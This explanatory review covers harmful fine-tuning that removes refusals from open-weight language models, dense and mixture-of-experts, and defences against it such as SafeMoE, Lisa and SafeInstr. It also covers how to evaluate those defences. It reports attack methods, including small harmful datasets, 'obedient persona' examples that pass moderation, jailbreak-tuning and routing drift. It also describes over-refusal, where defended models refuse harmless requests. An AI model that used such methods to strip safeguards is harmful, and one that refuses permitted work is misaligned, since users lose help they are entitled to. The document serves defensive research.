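# Defences against harmful fine-tuning of open-weight language models, dense and mixture-of-experts

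## Fine-tuning, refusal training and mixture-of-experts models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and retrain. People usually adapt such a model to a particular job, such as summarising dialogues or writing database queries, by fine-tuning it, which means retraining it on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove the model's refusals. This is called harmful fine-tuning, whether someone adds harmful examples on purpose or the damage is a side effect of harmless data.

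Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, most of them designed for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading defences work less well on these models.

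### How safety training produces refusals, and how fine-tuning removes them

Next-token prediction alone does not train a model to refuse anything. Developers usually teach refusal by training the model on harmful questions paired with safe answers, as *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes. They use either supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given answer, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer. Methods vary, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. An aligned model is the model after safety training and before the fine-tuning under study.

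Safety training changes which answers a model is likely to give to harmful requests. It appears to leave intact most of what the model learned in pretraining, so later fine-tuning only has to shift the probabilities back.

Supervised fine-tuning does this without any special machinery. Each of the *m* training examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the aligned model's parameters $\theta$ that minimises

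$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning makes the target answers as probable as possible. The objective sums over only the new examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the objective preserves the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

Huang and colleagues measured how a model changes during such a run. They started with Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, in the version without safety training. They did the safety training themselves, on 1,000 examples, so that they could keep measuring the model's error on those examples afterwards. They then fine-tuned the model on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled for sentiment, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. As the harmful share grew, the error on the safety data rose, which they interpret as forgetting. In runs on harmful data alone, the error on harmful answers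 fell, even for harmful examples that were not in the training set. The model had become more likely to comply with harmful requests in general. Accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not have detected the problem.

### The first findings, and the position in 2026

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were among the first to measure the problem. They fine-tuned two aligned models, the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the worst grade. Later work uses a similar measure, the harmfulness score, which is the percentage of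 responses to a fixed set of harmful requests that a judge model labels unsafe.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient persona" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

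(The starting values differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

Fine-tuning on ten examples did most of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost less than 20 US cents. On Llama-2, the ten-example run took five parameter updates. The persona examples contained no harmful content. They trained the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to open its answers with a promise to comply. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged these examples, so screening the training data for harmful text would have missed this attack.

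Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, also weakened refusals in both models, though much less than the deliberate attacks did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Their experiments do not separate these explanations. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the damage worse.

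In the experiments that Huang and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on SST2 alone hardly changed harmfulness. But the experimenters had picked a low learning rate partly because it kept harmfulness from rising much, and SST2's sentiment labels are very different from the open-ended answers in Alpaca. The result shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can be safe under some settings, but it is weak evidence that it usually is.

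These first findings concern older models, but the weakness has persisted. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including five that researchers had specially hardened. They scored responses with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that runs from 0 (refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). For every model, they found at least one attack that raised the average score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. Harmless fine-tuning still made responses more harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

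A larger model was no more resistant either. In a smaller set of trials, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, and it reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack. All of these models are dense, but Kim and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, was also vulnerable. Its harmfulness score rose from 2 to 84 after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples.

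When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it wrote that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. It also adversarially fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that the result still fell short of its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber capability. A model that has lost its refusals is willing to answer harmful requests, but a harmfulness score does not measure how much its answers would help someone.

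### Full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in the model. This needs a great deal of memory, because the usual optimisers keep running averages of the gradient for each parameter they train. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has since become standard in this literature. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices beside it:

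$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ together form a LoRA adapter. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so the two can be added, but because the rank $r$ is small, $BA$ can represent only a limited set of changes to $W$. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. In practice, a constant factor, $\alpha/r$, scales the product.

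*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical values: matrix dimensions of about 4,096 and a rank of 8. For one square matrix of that size the count is:

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 trainable parameters
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable parameters, or 0.4% as many

The saving grows with the model, because developers usually attach adapters to only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 and adapters on two types of attention matrix, the file that stores the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ and discard the adapter, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

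Training a small adapter is enough to remove refusals, and it costs the attacker less than full fine-tuning. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA reached an average StrongREJECT score of 0.81 across models, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two main parts. An attention block lets the representation of each token draw on the other tokens in the text. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A dense model has one feed-forward block per layer. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to build a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model in *DeepSeekMoE*. The feed-forward block in some or all layers is replaced with several blocks of the same structure, called experts. In each MoE layer, a small network called the router selects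 which experts process each token.

For one token in one layer, the computation runs as follows.

1. The attention block produces the token's hidden state $x$, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.
2. The router multiplies $x$ by its own weight matrix, which yields one score $r_i$ per expert.
3. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1: $p_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$. These are the routing weights.
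4. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
5. Each selected expert $E_i$ processes $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the whole procedure in one line for OLMoE, a small and fully open MoE model:

$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \; E_i(x)$$

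As a toy example, suppose there are four experts, $k = 2$, and the hidden state is $x = (1, 2)$. The router holds one vector per expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of that vector with $x$.

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Routing weight | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.133 | no |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.598 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.049 | no |
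| 4 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.220 | yes |

Only experts 2 and 4 run for this token. If expert 2 outputs (1, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0.5, 2), the layer's output is 0.598 × (1, 0) + 0.220 × (0.5, 2) = (0.708, 0.440).

Models differ in which experts the softmax in step 3 covers. In OLMoE it covers all the experts, so the two weights in the example add up to only 0.818. In gpt-oss it covers only the selected experts, so the same scores would give weights of 0.731 and 0.269, which add up to 1, and an output of (0.866, 0.538). Comparing routing weights between models therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

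Because of the hard cut-off in step 4, a modest change to the hidden state from fine-tuning can replace one expert with another. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues attached LoRA adapters only to attention matrices, so the routers and experts kept their original parameters. However, the attention blocks supply the hidden state from which the router computes its scores. Suppose fine-tuning moves the hidden state in the example from (1, 2) to (0.6, 2). With the same router vectors, the scores become 0.7, 2.0, −0.7 and 0.6, and expert 1 displaces expert 4. If refusals depended on expert 4 (such experts are called safety-critical in this literature), the refusal may disappear. Kim and colleagues call such changes in the routing weights on harmful requests safety routing drift.

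Larger models have far more possible routes than the toy case. Dai and colleagues calculate that choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation. The aim is for experts to specialise, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's experts do so in particular subject domains and vocabulary, and that any two experts rarely run together.

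### Routed and shared experts, and the models in use

The experts described so far are routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Dai and colleagues included them in DeepSeekMoE so that different routed experts would not each have to learn the same common knowledge. The layer adds the shared experts' unweighted output to the weighted sum of the routed experts' outputs. A shared expert therefore has no routing that could drift, and fine-tuning affects it much as it affects the feed-forward block of a dense model.

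Designers disagree about whether to include shared experts. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 57-billion-parameter model with 8 shared and 64 routed experts. Muennighoff and colleagues tested shared experts for OLMoE, found them ineffective and left them out.

The next table lists four open-weight models. The figures for OLMoE come from Muennighoff and colleagues, those for gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, those for Qwen3-30B-A3B from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and those for Llama 4 Scout from Kim and colleagues.

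| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts active per token | Shared experts | Parameters, active / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 1.3 / 6.9 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 3.3 / 30.5 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 3.6 / 20.9 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 17 / 109 billion |

Between 11% and 19% of the parameters are active for any one token, which makes the design economical. OLMoE needs about as much computation to run as a dense model with 1 billion parameters, but as much memory as one with 7 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues found that MoE models train about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters. By 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all released open-weight MoE models. Laboratories with modest resources can work with them too. *Mixture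 of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* uses two models of about 30 billion parameters, partly because the low active count makes fine-tuning feasible on standard graphics processors.

In gpt-oss-20b, the MoE blocks hold 91% of all parameters and the attention blocks about 3%. In the run that raised the model's harmfulness score to 84, Kim and colleagues trained adapters only in the attention blocks. These adapters had 4 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model.

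## How to set up a fair comparison of defences

Papers on defences often report large reductions in harmfulness, but few use the same test. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), an earlier version of the TamperBench toolkit, looked at 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets not used for any of the others.

Comparing defences requires deciding who controls the fine-tuning, which attack to run and what to measure. Each choice can change which defence looks best.

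### Who controls the fine-tuning

Researchers sort defences by when they are applied. An alignment-stage defence changes the safety training, before anyone fine-tunes the model. A fine-tuning-stage defence changes the fine-tuning run, for example by adding safe examples to the data. A post-fine-tuning defence repairs the weights after the run, before the model is deployed.

| Who applies the defence | Alignment stage | Fine-tuning stage | Post-fine-tuning stage |
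|---|---|---|---|
| A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers | yes | yes | yes |
| A developer who publishes a model's weights | yes | no | no |
| An organisation that downloads a published model and fine-tunes it in good faith | no | yes | yes |

The company in the first row offers fine-tuning as a service. Huang and colleagues describe the usual assumptions about such a service. The customer uploads a dataset but cannot choose the training method or its settings. The provider controls everything else and may filter the data. It wants the resulting model to stay safe and to perform the customer's task about as well as it would have without a defence. Repeating all of safety training after every job would be expensive and could undo the customer's fine-tuning.

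A developer who publishes weights has far less control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and that the developer has no central way to monitor them. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning will leave out any defence that is part of the run. The developer therefore depends on tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives when someone holding the weights tries to remove it. Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that a developer can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous.

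Many papers test a defence on open-weight models even though it can protect only a fine-tuning service. For example, Kim and colleagues tested their defence, SafeMoE, on eight open-weight mixture-of-experts models, including gpt-oss-20b. SafeMoE adds extra steps to the fine-tuning run, and they present it as protection for commercial providers. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-20b can fine-tune it without those steps. The results are therefore evidence about what a company could achieve if it fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b for its customers, but they do not show that the model resists tampering by people who download it.

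Ranking defences from different stages against each other is also misleading if the comparison doesn't state the difference. A defence that operates during fine-tuning can respond to the data, while an alignment-stage defence must work against data its designers have never seen. Kim and colleagues compared SafeMoE only with defences that act during or after fine-tuning. They argue that alignment-stage defences need separate tuning for each task, which would be impractical for a service whose customers bring many unknown tasks. Their comparison therefore doesn't help a developer who publishes weights choose an alignment-stage defence.

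Every defence in a comparison should start from the same aligned model. Some papers use a model that its developer has already aligned, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Others take a model without safety training and align it themselves, often on a small dataset. Refusals may be easier to remove from one of these models than from the other, whatever the defence.

### Which attack to run

Huang and colleagues list 31 defences, a few of them for image models, with the attacks on which their designers tested them. The list shows 10 defences tested only on harmless data, 11 only on harmful data and 10 on both. Huang and colleagues decline to say which type of defence works best against which attack, because the evidence does not allow it. Two of the defences that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, SafeInstr and SaLoRA, are among the 10 tested only on harmless data, so poor performance against harmful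 data would not contradict their designers' results.

The main settings are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Setting | Training data | Training settings | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data | about 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers | fixed | accidental damage |
| Mixed data | 5,000 task examples and 500 harmful ones | fixed | a customer whose upload is partly harmful |
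| Harmful data alone | 500 harmful examples | fixed | a customer or user who wants only to remove refusals |
| TamperBench search | 1,350 examples, usually all harmful | the best of 40 trials for each attack | an attacker who holds the weights |

Kim and colleagues used the first three settings. In the mixed setting, the task was either summarising dialogues or writing database queries, and harmful examples made up 9% of the data. (Other papers use other shares, such as 5% and 30% in SafeTuneBed.) Kim and colleagues applied the mixed setting to their three smaller models and the harmful-only setting to their five larger ones, so a difference in scores between the two groups could come from the models or the attack.

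The fourth setting is the only one in which the attacker can try again. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tune on harmless text and three on harmful answers, with one of those three using answers in French. Three more use jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests that have a particular wording or framing. The last alters the numerical representation of the input without changing the weights. Each fine-tuning attack follows the protocol below.

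1. The software runs 40 trials with different training settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. It uses the results of earlier trials to pick settings that are likely to make the model more harmful.
2. After each trial, it measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.
3. It discards every trial that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its value before the attack.
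4. It reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that remain.

The 10% limit is relative. A model that scored 45% before the attack must still score at least 40.5%.

This protocol is a much better guide than a single run to what a determined attacker could do, because a defence may hold at one learning rate and fail at another. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with few harmful examples and little training. Booster, an alignment-stage defence, did well against it on one model after careful tuning, but not against the full attack. Researchers who tested only a similarly weak attack could therefore accurately report that the defence worked.

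The protocol has limits. It applies the same search to harmless data and reports the most harmful trial, which is a worst case. An ordinary developer who fine-tunes once with sensible settings would usually do less damage. The protocol does not apply the search to the attack on the input representation, because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so that attack's milder results are not directly comparable with the rest. The search also does not cover everything an attacker could vary, such as the number of harmful examples. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using more harmful examples raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

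A fair comparison should report how much fine-tuning each defence withstands in both examples and steps. A step is one parameter update, usually on a batch of examples, so one pass through 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes about 313 steps. Casper and colleagues write that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside researchers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. The difference in units may explain part of this gap. Casper and colleagues also note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

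A comparison should also state whether the attacker, the defender or both could adapt. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack against each defended model, but in most of their tests they left the defences at their designers' recommended settings. Kim and colleagues tuned the competing defences and kept the attack fixed. Fixed training settings are reasonable for a fine-tuning service, where the customer controls the data but not the settings. A stricter test would let the attacker choose new data after learning how the defence works.

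Huang and colleagues insist that the harmful examples used for the attack, for building the defence and for the final test all be different. Otherwise a defence may succeed only because its designers had already seen the attack. Kim and colleagues appear to have tuned the competing defences on the same requests they used for the final scores, because the tuning results match the final scores for at least one model and task. This would make the tuned defences look slightly better than they are. Tuning on separate requests would remove the problem.

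### Measuring harmfulness

Kim and colleagues calculated the harmfulness score using JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and privacy. The fine-tuned model answers each request once, and Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, labels each response as safe or unsafe. The score is the number of unsafe responses out of 100.

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same requests, because the choice of requests heavily affects the score. Kim and colleagues repeated their main test with a second set of requests, HEx-PHI. For models fine-tuned on the mixed summarisation data with no defence, the score rose from 62 to 79.7 for OLMoE and fell from 49 to 33 for Qwen1.5-MoE.

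The scores must also come from the same judge, because judges make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that an older moderation model missed 7.7% of harmful examples and flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. A judge with those error rates would give a score of about 3.6 to a model that never gave an unsafe response. Llama Guard 4 may be more or less accurate, but the judge alone could account for a difference of two or three points between defences.

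Some papers count refusals by looking for key phrases such as "I cannot". SafeTuneBed (Hossain et al.) reports one such measure, which counts every response without a key phrase as a successful attack, alongside a grade from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o-mini. Keyword matching takes little compute, but it counts gibberish as a successful attack and a harmful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal.

StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 measure in TamperBench, also scores the quality of a harmful answer. This helps to identify models that comply but give answers of little use, though it can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The small model scored lower because its answers were worse, but a reader who saw only the overall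 scores might conclude that it was better protected. Papers that use StrongREJECT should report the refusal rate as well.

StrongREJECT also comes with two graders, which give different scores. The first is GPT-4o-mini with written instructions, and the second is a small model that StrongREJECT's developers trained to imitate such grades. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct without an added defence, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.85 with the first grader and 0.76 with the second. The choice of grader can also change whether a defence appears to work. CRL, an alignment-stage method, made no difference to the average with the first grader but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70 with the second.

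Hossain and colleagues checked how closely StrongREJECT agrees with three other safety tests. For each test, they ranked the 48 pairings of six models and eight attacks by how much the score changed after the attack. They calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings, which equal 1 if two tests produce the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Test compared with StrongREJECT | What it measures | Correlation |
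|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | compliance with 100 harmful requests | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap | willingness to assist with biological, chemical and cyber attacks | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval | violations of developers' usage policies, on a graded scale | 0.54 |

These correlations are moderate. Their squares, which give the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, range from about 50% for JailbreakBench to 29% for Policy-Eval. A defence that greatly reduces harm on one test will probably reduce it on the others, but when two defences score similarly, their order on one test is a poor guide to their order on another. The correlations are also uncertain because the 48 pairs come from only six models.

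### Measuring utility

A defence could keep a model safe by preventing it from learning anything, so every comparison also needs to measure task utility. For summaries, Kim and colleagues used Rouge-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the human summary is "Anna will bring cake" and the model writes "Anna will bake a cake". They share three of the four words in the human summary and three of the five in the model's, and the usual way of combining these shares gives a score of about 67 out of 100. Rouge-1 doesn't check accuracy, so the model's summary gets this score even though it wrongly says that Anna will bake the cake.

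For database queries, the metric was exact match, the percentage of queries identical to the reference answer. This is stricter because a correct query written in a different form counts as a failure.

Both scores are hard to interpret without the model's scores before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with no defence. On the summaries, OLMoE scored 31.8 before and 49.3 after, a gain of 17.5 points for the customer. A defence that lowers the score by one point therefore removes about 6% of the benefit. A defence that brought the score back to 31.8 would make the fine-tuning pointless, however safe the model was.

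When an attack uses only harmful data, there is no task performance to measure, so researchers measure general ability instead. Most use a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Kim and colleagues used 570 questions from MMLU-Redux, which has four options per question. Hossain and colleagues used 560 from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and harder questions. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU-Redux and 10% on MMLU-Pro, so scores on the two tests can't be compared directly.

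General ability matters for judging attacks as well as defences. When Hossain and colleagues let the search maximise StrongREJECT with no limit on lost utility, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The attacked model complied with harmful requests, but it did not do much better than guessing on knowledge questions and would probably have been of little use to an attacker. The 10% limit requires the attacked model to score at least 53%, which makes the test more realistic by excluding attacks that break the model.

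A utility budget is the loss of utility that a comparison allows. TamperBench sets a budget for the attacker. Kim and colleagues set one for the competing defences, which they tuned to minimise the harmfulness score while losing at most 1% in task accuracy. A different budget can change which defence ranks first, so a comparison should state its budget and whether it is relative or in percentage points.

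A limit on how far an attack may lower a model's score does not measure how much the defence had already lowered it. TamperBench measures the allowed 10% drop relative to the model's score just before the attack. If a defence had already reduced that score from 45% to 20%, an attack would pass as long as the score stayed above 18%. A comparison therefore needs both the defended model's score before any attack and the undefended model's score.

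Hossain and colleagues also tested whether changes in MMLU-Pro scores reflect changes in other abilities. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores. This matters because biology is one of the fields in which people worry most about misuse. An attack could meet the MMLU-Pro limit and still leave it unclear whether the model had kept the biology skills that would make it dangerous.

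Formatting can also distort these scores. One specially hardened version of Llama-3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, partly because it often wrote out an answer without giving the letter that the scoring program looked for. The score rose to 24% when a language model graded the same responses, but most of the loss was real.

### Sampling error with 100 requests

JailbreakBench's 100 requests are a small sample of everything a user might ask. Even with a perfect judge, another 100 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. For a small percentage, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

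$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed share of unsafe responses, $n$ is the number of requests and $z$ is 1.96. With 5 unsafe responses out of 100, the formula gives (0.0692 ± 0.0468) / 1.0384, an interval of 2.2% to 11.2%. The table gives the interval for several scores.

| Harmfulness score, 100 requests | 95% interval |
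|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 to 11.2 |
| 13 | 7.8 to 21.0 |
| 62 | 52.2 to 70.9 |

Kim and colleagues report all four of these scores for OLMoE and the summarisation task. The aligned model scored 0, and fine-tuning without a defence raised the score to 62. The score was 5 with SafeMoE and 13 with SafeDelta, which is applied after fine-tuning. Both defences clearly helped, because their intervals are far below that of the undefended model. SafeMoE's advantage over SafeDelta is less certain, because their intervals overlap.

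Because both models answered the same requests, the comparison should use only the requests on which their results differ. Overlapping intervals are not enough to tell whether one defence is better. If the 5 requests that defeated SafeMoE were all among the 13 that defeated SafeDelta, the models would differ on 8 requests, all in SafeMoE's favour. Two equally good defences would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If no request defeated both models, the split would be 13 to 5, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the totals alone, so researchers should publish the result for each request.

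More requests would also help, since 400 would shrink the interval around a score of 5 to roughly 3 to 8. A small advantage is more convincing when it recurs across many models and tasks.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Fine-tuning also involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, so a second run with the same settings might give a different score. Kim and colleagues report a single score for each combination of model, task and defence. Repeating each run several times would show how much of a difference in scores comes from chance in training.

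Utility scores have the same problem. If a model scores 45% on 560 MMLU-Pro questions, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss that TamperBench's 10% limit allows. The uncertainty about the loss may be smaller, because the model answers the same questions before and after the attack, but some trials will still land on the wrong side of the limit by chance. Picking the best of 40 trials also favours those whose harmfulness score came out too high by chance.

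### Refusal of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have a harmfulness score of 0. Measuring task utility would reveal this problem, but could easily miss milder over-refusal, where a model refuses only some harmless requests. For example, a model may summarise dialogues and write database queries well but refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer, because the question contains the word "kill".

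Over-refusal is a particular risk for these defences because many of them work by strengthening whatever makes the model refuse. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, SafeMoE made the experts associated with refusal more active than they had been in the original aligned model. With SafeMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0 for harmfulness on the summarisation task, compared with 3 for the aligned model. This may be a real improvement, or the model may have become more likely to refuse in general. We can't tell which from the utility scores, because summaries, database queries and multiple-choice questions rarely look dangerous.

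General ability tests catch severe cases of excessive refusal. Hossain and colleagues found that one defence, T-Vaccine, left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an MMLU-Pro score of 7% when the prompt contained no worked examples, partly because the model refused ordinary questions. For milder cases, their toolkit includes XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The natural measure is the percentage of these requests that the model refuses, and the right baseline is the aligned model before fine-tuning, since it will usually refuse a few already.

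## Defences for dense models applied during or after fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can change the training run, repair the weights afterwards, or both. Most defences for this situation assume the company has a small set of safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals. They also assume it can't reliably pick out the harmful examples in a customer's data. Researchers developed and tested the defences described here on dense models.

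### Training on refusals alongside the task

The simplest defence, which later papers call SafeInstr, is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and trained three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. With 500 to 1,000 safety examples, the models' answers became much less harmful, and scores on three question-answering tests hardly changed.

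The models here had no safety training to lose, and the data contained no added harmful examples, so this was not a test of harmful fine-tuning. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SafeInstr against harmful fine-tuning in *SafeGrad*. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, an aligned model from Google, on 1,000 examples from SST2 and a harmful dataset, and gave SafeInstr 100 safety examples. With 50 harmful examples in the data, the model's harmfulness score was 3.1 with SafeInstr and 34.9 without a defence. With 250 harmful examples, the scores were 37.5 and 53.8.

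In the second case, the harmful examples outnumbered the refusals by more than two to one. A company could add more refusals, but it doesn't know how many harmful examples a customer has uploaded, and adding too many refusals makes the model overcautious. After training on 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless requests from XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The form of the safety examples also matters. Models that had learned to refuse questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models that had learned to refuse instructions.

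*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two kinds of data but alternates between them. By default, it trains for 100 steps on safety examples, then 900 on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Alternation alone gave little protection. On Llama-2-7B, with SST2 data of which 10% was harmful, the harmfulness score was 51.6 without safety steps and 48.4 with the 100/900 split. An equal split lowered it only to 46.0 and required many more safety steps. Huang and colleagues suspected that each phase moved the weights too far and undid the other's effect.

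Lisa therefore adds a proximal penalty, which discourages each phase from moving far from the point where the previous one stopped. Let $f$ be the loss (the error that training minimises) on the safety examples, $h$ the loss on the customer's data, and $w_t$ the weights at the start of cycle $t$. The two phases approximately solve

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

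$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, with a safety loss of $\frac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and a task loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. If each phase runs to completion without a penalty, $w$ jumps between 0 and 10, and the run ends at 10 with the safety training forgotten. With $\rho = 1$, the safety phase settles at about 3.3 and the task phase at about 6.7. With $\rho = 9$, they settle at about 4.7 and 5.3, close to 5, the value that minimises the sum of the two losses.

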